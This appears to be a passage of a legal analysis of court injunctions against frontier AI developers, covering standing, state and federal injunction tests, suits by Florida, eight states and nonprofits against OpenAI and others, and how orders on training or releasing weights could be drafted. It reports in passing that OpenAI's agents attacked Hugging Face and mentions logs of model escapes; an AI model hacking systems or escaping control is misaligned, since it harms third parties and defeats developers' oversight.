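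Early disclosure would help the plaintiff most, since the developer holds the best evidence. Parties normally have to wait before they can demand documents, but a judge can shorten the wait. In *Corporate Synergies Group, LLC v. Gregory Andrews*, the trial judge temporarily restrained the defendant and ordered written questions, then documents and depositions, before the injunction hearing. A plaintiff suing an AI developer should request only a few things, such as test results for the model now in training, the log of known escapes, and records of any decision to continue despite a warning. A broad request would invite a dispute over trade secrets that could outlast the emergency, and in the Amchitka case the government's papers came out five days before the bomb went off.

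Finally, the judge can hold the trial at once. Rule 65(a)(2), as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs*, lets a court "advance the trial on the merits and consolidate it with the hearing". The parties keep any right to a jury, and under *Camenisch* they must have clear notice so that they can prepare. The judge would hear the experts under cross-examination and could then issue a permanent injunction. Asking for this is risky for the plaintiff because a loss at trial is final. She might have to wait for a new model or another incident before any court would hear her again.

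## State courts and state attorneys general

Florida, a group of eight states and a coalition of nonprofits all sued frontier developers in state court in 2026. Plaintiffs there do not need Article III standing. State courts also apply their own state's test for an injunction, which can be easier to meet than the federal test in *Winter*, especially when the plaintiff is the state.

### Suing without Article III standing

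In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association challenged a state law on mining leases because they thought companies were paying too little for land meant to earn money for schools. They won in Arizona's courts, and the companies went to the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the plaintiffs could not have brought their case in federal court, but their victory stood because "the constraints of Article III do not apply to state courts", even in disputes about federal law.

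The decision also helped defendants. The justices agreed to review the case because the Arizona judgment had injured the mining companies that were appealing. An AI developer that loses in state court could therefore ask the Supreme Court to reverse on a federal ground such as free speech, even if the plaintiff never had federal standing. A nonprofit that lost on the same ground probably could not appeal to the Court. In *Doremus v. Board of Education* (1952), the Court turned away taxpayers who had lost in New Jersey's courts, because they had no injury that a federal court would recognise.

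Each state has its own rules about who may sue. The Florida Supreme Court wrote in *Department of Revenue v. Kuhnlein* (1994) that standing exists in Florida, but not in the "rigid sense" that federal courts give it. Uthmeier has little need for that leniency because Florida's consumer protection statute names his office as an enforcer, while the nonprofits in San Francisco must prove more to show that they may sue.

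### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing small businesses over trivial violations and then offering to settle. In November 2004, voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. The loss can be tiny. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let shoppers sue because they had paid for locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label.

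A resident who fears that an AI system will kill her has not lost any money, so she could not use this law. An organisation may be able to, because of *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy meant to stop doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association said that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and fighting the policy. The lower courts threw the case out, but the California Supreme Court ruled that staff time is worth money and that losing it can satisfy Proposition 64. Under the ruling, the organisation must have acted to protect a "bona fide, preexisting mission", and it cannot count the cost of the lawsuit itself.

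The four nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They say they diverted resources to respond to the "acute harms" that each company's advancing models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Heat Initiative may have the best claim. Its chief executive says in the press release published by Orlando Advocate that the group has spent years fighting for protections for children, and that these won't be enough if companies build systems they cannot control. If staff left that work to deal with AI agents, the group resembles the medical association. The Alliance for Secure AI has a weaker claim because warning people about AI is its normal work, so a judge may ask what it gave up.

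This theory lets the nonprofits get into court without predicting a catastrophe, because they have already spent the staff time. But in *Clapper*, the Supreme Court refused to accept this kind of spending as an injury unless the feared harm was certainly impending.

The developers have a good answer in the text of Proposition 64, where the voters declared that they wanted to stop suits by people who had not been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The developers can argue that federal decisions therefore control what counts as an injury. Those include the 2024 mifepristone case, decided a year after *Aetna*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group cannot gain standing merely by spending money. A San Francisco trial judge still has to follow *Aetna*, since the California Supreme Court has the last word on the meaning of a California statute,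 but the California Supreme Court could narrow that ruling on appeal.

If the nonprofits do have standing, they can ask a California court for an order that protects the general public, even if their own injury is only a few hundred hours of lost staff time. The California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a private plaintiff who meets Proposition 64's requirements may seek a public injunction, an order mainly aimed at "prohibiting unlawful acts that threaten future injury to the general public". A federal judge would limit the order to what is needed to remedy that lost time.

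### Preliminary injunctions in California

When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how the harm the plaintiff is likely to suffer before trial without the order compares with the harm the defendant is likely to suffer under it. The stronger the plaintiff's case on one factor, the less she has to show on the other.

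The California Supreme Court applied this test in *Butt v. State of California* (1992). A school district near San Francisco had run out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early. A judge ordered the state to keep them open, and the high court upheld that part of his order. It also held that a plaintiff must have at least "some possibility" of winning at trial. That standard is much lower than the likely success *Winter* requires, and probably lower than the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions." This may be the most valuable difference between state and federal courts for the nonprofits, because their claim that building a superintelligence is illegal is untested.

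California does not list irreparable harm as a separate factor, but its courts still consider it. The state's statute allows preliminary injunctions against conduct that would cause "great or irreparable injury" during the lawsuit, and appeals courts often refuse an order when the plaintiff shows no such threat. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a dispute between a church and its governing body, one such court wrote that judges cannot issue injunctions "in a vacuum based on the proponents' fears about something that may happen". The developers will surely quote this. But the court also wanted evidence that the defendant really intended to do what the injunction would forbid. Nobody doubts that the five companies intend to train more capable models, but it is uncertain what those models would do, and the nonprofits still have to show that harm is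 likely before trial.

A public plaintiff gets more help. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a company ran a waste disposal site in the desert near the Mexican border. The county said that the company was taking in waste that its land-use permit did not allow, and won a preliminary injunction. The California Supreme Court upheld it and set out how a judge should proceed when a government enforces a law that specifically provides for injunctions:

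1. The government must show that it is reasonably probable that it will win.
2. If it does, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms on both sides, along with the strength of the case.

The court reasoned that lawmakers had already decided that breaking the law hurts the public, so a judge should not make the government prove it.

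*People v. Uber Technologies* (2020) shows how much disruption a California court will accept on this basis. California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft under the Unfair Competition Law for treating their drivers as contractors. The companies warned that they might have to shut down in the state. A San Francisco judge granted a preliminary injunction anyway, and an appeals court upheld it that October, partly because a company suffers no grave harm from having to obey the law. The order never took effect, since voters exempted the companies a few weeks later. The attorney general won it by relying on a recent statute defining who counted as an employee. Rob Bonta, who has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, could similarly rely on laws against hacking, but he has no statute that forbids training a dangerous model.

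The nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they don't get the presumption at all.

In California, an appeal normally automatically suspends a court order that requires a defendant to do something, but an order that only forbids something stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it. The California Supreme Court confirmed this distinction in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). A ban on starting new training runs would therefore probably stay in force during an appeal, while an order to hand an unreleased model to outside testers would probably be suspended.

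### What Florida's attorney general can skip

Florida's ordinary test is close to *Winter*. Under the Florida Supreme Court's decision in the abortion case *Gainesville Woman Care v. State* (2017), the plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, the lack of an adequate legal remedy (normally money), likely irreparable harm, and that the order would serve the public interest. The test omits the balance of hardships, but judges tend to consider it along with the public interest. A private plaintiff who feared an AI catastrophe would therefore gain very little by suing in Florida state court rather than federal court.

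Uthmeier relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act to avoid most of these requirements. According to Tom's Hardware, he argues that he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can establish by showing that he will probably win. Florida appeals courts have accepted this reading in suits under the same statute, including *Millennium Communications v. Office of the Attorney General* (2000). The statute also lets him act against anyone who is "likely to violate" it, so he does not have to wait for a violation.

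Federal judges are less willing to grant governments injunctions. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the permit that federal water law required. The Supreme Court held that the judge did not have to order the Navy to stop, because a statute that authorises injunctions does not by itself take away a court's discretion to refuse one.

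| Court and plaintiff | Chance of winning | Harm before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, anyone | Likely | Irreparable harm must be likely |
| California, private plaintiff | At least some possibility, more if the harm is weak | Compared with the defendant's harm |
| California, government enforcing a law that provides for injunctions | Reasonably probable | Presumed to outweigh the defendant's, unless that is grave or irreparable |
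| Florida, private plaintiff | Substantial likelihood | Irreparable harm must be likely, and money must be inadequate |
| Florida, attorney general under the consumer statute | Substantial likelihood | No separate proof, on Uthmeier's reading |

Excusing a state from proving harm makes sense when the legislature has already condemned the conduct. Florida's legislature has condemned deceiving consumers, so a judge can presume that deceptive advertising for ChatGPT hurts people. But the legislature has not outlawed training AI models. OpenAI can therefore argue that the presumption should cover only the orders about advertising, and that Uthmeier must prove the danger of a new model as any other plaintiff would. I think that argument is logically right, although the Florida cases don't make this distinction so clearly.

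### Florida v. OpenAI

Uthmeier filed his suit on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, Florida, against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. He is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and an injunction.

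The suit originally concerned a product already on sale, not catastrophe. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a privacy group's summary, describes allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide while OpenAI marketed it as safe. OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until July.

The motion of 28 September, which runs to 39 pages, added the newer fears to the older case. Besides the ban on developing models without independent approval and the ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, Uthmeier asked the judge to order OpenAI to stop:

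- collecting data from children under 13 without notice and parental consent;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- presenting ChatGPT as having human attributes, which covers its use of first-person language, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Most of these orders match the June claims well. If OpenAI has misled Floridians about safety, a judge can order it to stop. The ban on development matches them much less well, because a company can train a model without telling consumers anything. Uthmeier's best argument for connecting the ban to the claims probably rests on a line from the motion that WLRN quotes: "Defendants admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works." He could argue that selling such a service is unfair, and that building a more powerful version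 would make the unfairness worse. OpenAI would reply that this is a reason to restrict its sales in Florida but not its research in San Francisco.

Where the research takes place also affects the court's power over the company. Florida's June *Complaint* bases jurisdiction on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state, thousands of them in Highlands County. Those users easily support jurisdiction over a claim about what ChatGPT told them, but less clearly over a claim about models nobody in Florida has used.

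A judge could therefore grant the orders about children and advertising and refuse the one about development, which seems the most likely way for Uthmeier to win something. His motion was still pending in mid-November, about seven weeks after he filed it, according to court records cited by Hindustan Times. Jane Doe got her restraining order against OpenAI within days. A judge can act that fast to lock one man's account but will want to hear much more before stopping a company's research.

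### Has OpenAI asked to be stopped?

Uthmeier's comparison of OpenAI to Ulysses at the mast has drawn the most attention. In the motion, Florida tells the defendants that it is "answering your cry for help". In a video released the same day, Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, "he can join our ask to the court".

The Ulysses comparison gives Uthmeier an answer when OpenAI opposes the motion. Ulysses told his sailors beforehand to ignore him if he later begged them to untie him, so Uthmeier can argue that the restraint was meant to withstand this kind of objection. He can also argue that if Altman meant what he told the UN Security Council, the order would burden OpenAI little, and if he didn't, he misled the public about safety, which is what Florida is suing over.

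OpenAI can escape the dilemma because it has asked for rules that cover the whole industry, which is different from consenting to an order that binds only OpenAI. Altman also didn't ask for a particular approver. Uthmeier's version leaves open who the independent third party would be, and OpenAI might dislike whoever is chosen. As for deception, a statement about what companies *should* do is an opinion about policy and would be hard to treat as a false claim about a product.

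OpenAI could add that the First Amendment protects asking a government for regulation, and that executives would stop warning anyone if judges punished them for it. That is a fair concern, but Uthmeier doesn't need to punish the statements. He can use them, like any other admission, as evidence of how much the order would burden the company.

A judge may weigh Altman's remarks when she considers hardship, but only after finding that OpenAI is probably breaking a Florida law. If OpenAI accepted Uthmeier's invitation and agreed to an order, Florida could get a restriction on development that it might never win in court. Parties can agree to an order that goes further than a judge could impose after a trial, as the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), a case about promotions in a fire department.

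### Eight states on one day

On 14 October 2026, eight more attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable users in serious danger. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle 2026) describes the suits as coordinated.

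These cases are mostly about harm that has already happened, such as ChatGPT allegedly coaching users to hurt themselves or other people. But Hindustan Times reports that, besides financial penalties, the states are asking for a ban on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This request is narrower than Florida's because OpenAI could still train ordinary models without anyone's approval. It addresses the danger that worries many researchers most, though a judge would struggle to decide when a model's values are close enough to ours.

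Nothing in the coverage suggests that any of the eight has asked for that ban before trial. If they do, OpenAI will have to defend itself in front of eight judges who apply eight versions of the test. Suppose each judge has a 10 percent chance of granting a ban on development. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one judge would grant it is:

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

A company sued in many states would probably lose somewhere, even though it would probably win in each court. The chance of a loss is lower than it would be if the decisions were independent, because the judges would read one another's opinions and hear much the same evidence. Defendants in this position often try to combine the cases, but the federal procedure for combining suits from different states covers only cases in federal court.

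Attorneys general can also settle. They answer to voters, who may care more about chatbots and children than about extinction, and a company can offer money and child safety measures if the state drops its demand about self-improving models. Florida and New Mexico were the only states to reject a recent $18 billion child safety settlement with Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. People who fear a catastrophe and rely on a state to sue have no say in whether it settles.

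### The nonprofits have not asked for an early order

The nonprofits' suit of 12 November is the only one of these cases that is mainly about catastrophe, and the only one against all five leading American developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. In their complaint for injunctive relief, the nonprofits ask the judge to freeze the development and release of new frontier models. But that request is for an order at the end of the case. To get one earlier, they have to file a separate motion with sworn evidence.

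They do not appear to have moved for a preliminary injunction or a restraining order. Neither their press release nor the November news coverage mentions such a motion, although Platkin said he wanted the court to act before the damage was irreversible. Jane Doe's lawyers showed that a plaintiff in the same courthouse can move quickly. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) asked at once for a restraining order, an order making OpenAI explain why a preliminary injunction should not follow, and permission to demand documents early.

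The nonprofits may have good reasons to wait. They might want more evidence from the companies first, or they might think that a judge who refuses a preliminary injunction in the first month will be harder to persuade in the second year. But every month without a motion strengthens the developers' argument that there is no emergency.

### Moving the case to federal court

A defendant can try to take away the plaintiff's advantages in state court by removing the case, which means transferring it to the federal court in the same area. The defendant doesn't need permission to do this. Once it files a notice, usually within 30 days of receiving the complaint, the state judge must immediately stop work on the case. If she has already issued a restraining order without notifying the defendant, it stays in force, but only for about as long as a federal restraining order would last. A plaintiff who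 is waiting for a ruling on a preliminary injunction has to start again before a new judge, who will probably apply *Winter*.

The defendant may remove a case only if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. For these suits, that normally requires either a claim that arises under federal law or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a developer can't use the second ground against an attorney general who sues in the state's own name. A developer would also have trouble using it against the nonprofits, because a defendant who relies only on that ground generally can't remove a case from the courts of its home state, and four of the five companies have their headquarters in California.

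The remaining ground for removal is federal law, which OpenAI invoked in July to move Florida's case to federal court. Florida's lawyers had anticipated this, writing in the June complaint that they asserted no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to show what Florida law should treat as unfair. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and says the company only wanted to delay the case.

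Judge Aileen Cannon agreed that the case did not belong in her court. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September, gives two reasons:

- A state consumer protection claim does not become a federal claim because the plaintiff uses the breach of a federal law to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), in which families blamed a drug company for birth defects and cited its breach of federal labelling rules.
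- Complete pre-emption did not apply. This is a rare doctrine under which Congress has replaced a whole area of state law with an exclusively federal claim, as it has for many disputes over employee benefits. Ordinary pre-emption is only a defence, and a defendant can raise it in state court.

Federal appeals courts usually cannot review an order that returns a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction, so the remand settled which court would hear the case. Uthmeier filed his motion for a temporary injunction less than three weeks later.

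The developers could try the same thing in San Francisco if the nonprofits rely on the federal hacking statute to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful. Cannon's ruling does not bind a judge in California, but the same reasoning would apply. The nonprofits could instead use California's own law against hacking. A plaintiff who has pleaded federal claims can also return to state court by deleting them after removal, as the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025).

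Removal can still delay a case for years. Baltimore sued a group of oil companies over climate change in July 2018. The companies removed the case, partly by arguing that they had produced oil under the direction of federal officials, a ground that does allow an appeal. The dispute over which court should hear the case went to the Supreme Court and back, and did not end until April 2023. OpenAI and its rivals also do work for the federal government, so they might try the same argument, though it would be hard to show that a federal official directed an agent to break into Hugging Face.

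If a defendant removes a case to federal court and the judge finds that the plaintiff lacks Article III standing, under federal law the judge "shall" remand it, or send it back to state court. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), drivers sued the operator of an airport car park in Ohio for printing too much card information on their receipts. The company removed the case because the claim was federal, then asked the federal judge to dismiss it because the drivers had no injury. The judge dismissed it, but the Seventh Circuit ordered the case sent back to state court. As the party that had removed the case, the company had to show that the drivers had standing, but it had argued that they did not. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), though it left some doubt about whether a judge must remand a case when doing so would plainly be futile.

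An AI developer that removed a catastrophe case from state to federal court would therefore have to argue that the plaintiff's injury is real and imminent enough for a federal court. That would be an uncomfortable argument for a company to put in writing when the injury is mass death caused by its own product. Judge Otake's finding that Hunt lacked standing ended his first complaint. If Hunt had instead filed in a Hawaii state court in 2025, and OpenAI had removed the case because the company is based in California, the same finding would have sent the case back to state court, where OpenAI could not have used its best argument again.

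## What an order could forbid

A judge who restrains an AI developer has to word the order carefully, because a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and the judge can fine it daily until it complies. The developer's lawyers will look for gaps in the text, and an appeals court may cancel an order that is too vague.

### Naming the forbidden act

Rule 65(d) requires a federal judge to give reasons for an injunction, state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in the order itself (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). Florida's rule is almost identical. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in New Orleans, wrote that the parties must be able to interpret an injunction from its "four corners", and quoted the Supreme Court's concern about punishing someone under "a decree too vague to be understood".

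A court order against a "pause" has already proved too vague. In 2021 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered the Biden administration to stop pausing its sales of oil and gas leases. The Fifth Circuit (2022) cancelled the injunction. According to 600 Camp's *Pause Unpaused* (2022), a post on a blog about that court, the appeals judges could not tell whether he had forbidden an unwritten policy, a written one, or the president's executive order. He issued a clearer final order the next day, so vague wording is often easy to repair, but an AI developer might use the interval to start a training run.

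Orders about software can be similarly unclear. A California judge ordered Topcon, a maker of eye-care equipment, to stop using a competitor's trade secrets. Linn (2022), writing for the federal appeals court that hears patent cases, sent part of the order back because it did not make clear whether Topcon had to stop using its own software platform.

Judges' orders against OpenAI in trademark cases were much easier to write. In November 2025 a judge granted a restraining order to Cameo, which sells personalised videos. The order applied to OpenAI's officers, directors and employees (Northern District of California, *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025)). A later injunction barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo", or anything confusingly similar, in its video generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*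 (2026). Anyone with the app could check whether OpenAI had obeyed, whereas a plaintiff cannot see the computers on which a model is trained.

### Three draft orders

An order forbidding a developer to build any model more capable than its current best would be hard to enforce through civil contempt because its scope would be unclear. A new model may be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at chemistry, and the order wouldn't specify which counts. The developer also can't be sure how capable a model is until it has trained and tested it, so it could break the order without knowing. The plaintiff must prove civil contempt by clear and convincing evidence, and under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) a judge should not find contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order covered the conduct.

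A limit on computing power would work better. California's SB 53 already defines a frontier model by the number of calculations that went into training it, with a threshold of 10^26. A developer knows that number before it starts, and an outsider could check it against the company's logs, electricity use and bills from cloud providers. But developers keep learning to train more efficiently. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued through an eighteen-month injunction, the gain would be:

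2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8

A developer that stayed under a fixed limit on computing could therefore end up with a model that would have needed almost five times as much computing when the judge wrote the order. The judge could lower the limit every few months, but she would need an expert to tell her by how much. She would also have to count runs that build on one another as a single run, or the developer could avoid the limit by splitting a big run into pieces.

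An order could forbid a company to train any model without approval from an independent third party, which is roughly what Florida wants from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that Florida wants this requirement to last as long as the case does. A breach would be easy to spot, because the company either has a signed approval dated before the training run or doesn't. But the order leaves out everything the approver would need, including a standard for approval. If the approver never signed, the order would become a total ban that the judge had not considered, and if the approver signed everything, it would have no effect. The order would also cover the small, harmless models that a large AI company trains all the time.

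The Microsoft antitrust case offers a model for monitoring compliance with an order. Under the 2002 judgment, the government chose one member of a technical committee, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The members could inspect Microsoft's source code and interview its staff. Microsoft had agreed to this in a settlement, however, and in 2003 the D.C. Circuit held that a judge could not impose a monitor with broad investigative powers on the Interior Department against its will. That ruling rested partly on the department's place in the executive branch, so a private company would have a weaker objection. Still, an order would be safer on appeal if the judge kept the final decision and the experts only advised her.

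An order not to release a particular set of model weights would be the clearest to draft. A digital fingerprint computed from the weights file would identify any exact copy, and if the company published the file, the plaintiff would probably find out within hours. The order would still need to cover altered versions, since changing one number among billions changes the fingerprint. It should also specify whether selling access through the company's own servers counts as a release. Its main weakness is that a fine for violating it could not undo the release.

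An order about a particular model can also forbid too much. In March 2026 a man in Vermont asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model, claiming that he had identified four different entities. The Vermont Superior Court denied the request a day after he filed it (*Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026). Taken literally, a ban on altering the model would have stopped OpenAI from fixing safety faults.

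### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knows about the order and actively works with them to break it. A cloud company that knowingly rented out computers for a forbidden training run could be in contempt too. But a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", as Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), so a researcher who resigned and joined a rival would be free to do the same work there, unless he was secretly acting for his old employer.

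Federal courts must also consider whom the order protects. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that universal injunctions, which block a policy nationwide, probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. Judges had used them to block President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but no more than they need.

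*CASA* would do little to narrow an order meant to prevent a catastrophe, because no court could protect one plaintiff from a worldwide pandemic or an escaped model while leaving everyone else exposed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a woman who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The court can only order the neighbour to turn it down, which helps everyone else on the street as well. *CASA* would restrict a plaintiff such as Hugging Face much more, because an order covering only its own computers might give it complete relief. The ruling interprets a federal statute about federal courts, so it doesn't bind state judges in Florida or San Francisco.

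### Training in another state or another country

Tom's Hardware reads the phrase "effective throughout the state" in the injunction provision Florida cites to mean that an order would have no force elsewhere. That is probably right about the statute, but in general a court with power over a defendant can forbid it to act in other places. In *New Jersey v. City of New York* (1931), the Supreme Court ordered New York to stop dumping garbage that washed up on New Jersey's beaches, although the city said it dumped the garbage outside American waters.

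Florida's consumer statute may not cover training in another state, because it protects people who deal with businesses in Florida, and a training run in Texas doesn't sell them anything. Uthmeier could avoid this problem by asking for a narrower order, barring OpenAI from offering in Florida any new model that lacked independent approval. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though farmers raised nearly all those pigs in other states. But an order limited to what OpenAI offers in Florida would do little to prevent a disaster that began inside the company's research computers.

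The nonprofits' position is better because most of the companies they sued have headquarters in California, but many of the data centres are elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime worked in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay for it. A developer would argue that the law likewise doesn't cover a decision made in San Francisco to train a model in Texas. The nonprofits could answer that Oracle broke the law where it failed to pay its workers, whereas a dangerous model threatens Californians wherever it runs.

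If an American developer moved its training abroad, the judge could still hold the parent company in contempt, provided the order covered its subsidiaries and the law behind the order applied overseas. A foreign court would probably not enforce her fines, but she could collect them from the company's American assets.

### Orders that stop speech in advance

A developer would also object that the order violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court is most suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens. Such an order keeps the public from judging the speech for itself, and a speaker who defies it can go to jail even if a court later finds the order unconstitutional.

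In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a Minnesota judge had shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper as a public nuisance, and the Supreme Court reversed him, 5–4. The Court left room for exceptions in extreme cases, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would allow an injunction only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

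Eight years later a judge thought he had found such a case. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without access to secret documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which allows injunctions against revealing nuclear weapons data.

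In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that the magazine's article would not let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage its freedom to publish, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". After the magazine refused his suggestion that a panel of experts mediate, he granted a preliminary injunction in March.

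The government dropped its suit in September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, after a Madison newspaper printed a letter to a senator that described much of the same design. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, had written the letter. Morland's article appeared in the November issue, and nobody is known to have built a bomb with its help.

Warren came closer than any other American judge to granting an injunction on the ground that a small chance of an enormous loss outweighed everything else. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would surely quote him, but the precedent is weak. No appeals court ever reviewed his reasoning, and he ruled long before *Winter* required likely harm. The government also had a statute that outlawed the disclosure, while the plaintiffs in the AI cases can point to no law against building a dangerous model. The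 order failed in practice because it bound one magazine and the information was already available to anyone patient enough to assemble it.

### The gun files

In 2013 Cody Wilson, who ran a Texas group called Defense Distributed, posted files that let people make a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told him to take them down under its arms export rules, and he sued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let him publish from 1 August. A group of states sued in Seattle, arguing that the department had dropped the restriction without notifying Congress as the law required. Judge Robert Lasnik issued a restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction four weeks later.

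In *Washington v. Department of State* (2018), Judge Lasnik found that untraceable plastic guns would probably cause the states irreparable harm, even though that harm depended on what criminals would do with them. Defense Distributed argued that its files for printing the guns were speech. Lasnik thought the danger far outweighed the burden on speech, partly because his order only restored the export rules. Defense Distributed's founder, Cody Wilson, could not post the files online, where foreigners could get them, but he could still mail or email them to Americans. The day after the ruling, he announced that he would sell them to American customers.

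Judge Lasnik's order on the 3D-printed gun files helps a plaintiff who wants to stop a developer from publishing model weights, because he treated a file's release as a harm worth preventing before anyone was hurt. People had already downloaded the gun files about 100,000 times in 2013, so his order could only make them harder to find. An order against weights that nobody outside the company has would protect much more. But the states won because a federal agency failed to follow required procedure, and that argument wouldn't work against a developer that publishes its own model, since it doesn't need an agency's permission.

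### Are AI outputs, code and weights speech?

Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a boy's suicide, the company behind Character.AI argued that they are. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that at such an early stage, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

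Her ruling left the question open. Barthold (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, and that treating it otherwise would be worse because the government could then decide what answers an AI may give. Conway's doubts are harder to apply when a person uses AI to express something of their own. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election videos after a maker of political parodies sued.

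Two pending disputes may produce clearer answers. In the first, the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the shooting suits in late November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In the second, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to undress the people in them. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, dislike both Musk and the tools but think the law bans far too much. The Minnesota case is closer to a suit over dangerous models, since the state is trying to ban a capability.

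No court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. The nearest precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a hacker magazine that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code is speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. It still upheld an injunction against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Weights seem even less like speech than the DVD program, because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand them. A developer could answer that researchers study published weights to learn how models work, much as programmers study code.

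### Whether training is easier to stop than publishing

Training a model probably has less First Amendment protection than publishing one, because nobody outside the company receives a message during training. The free-speech advocacy group FIRE explains the usual test for partly expressive acts in *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* The Supreme Court set out the test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), after a man burnt his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government may restrict such an act if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message, and if it restricts no more expression than that reason requires.

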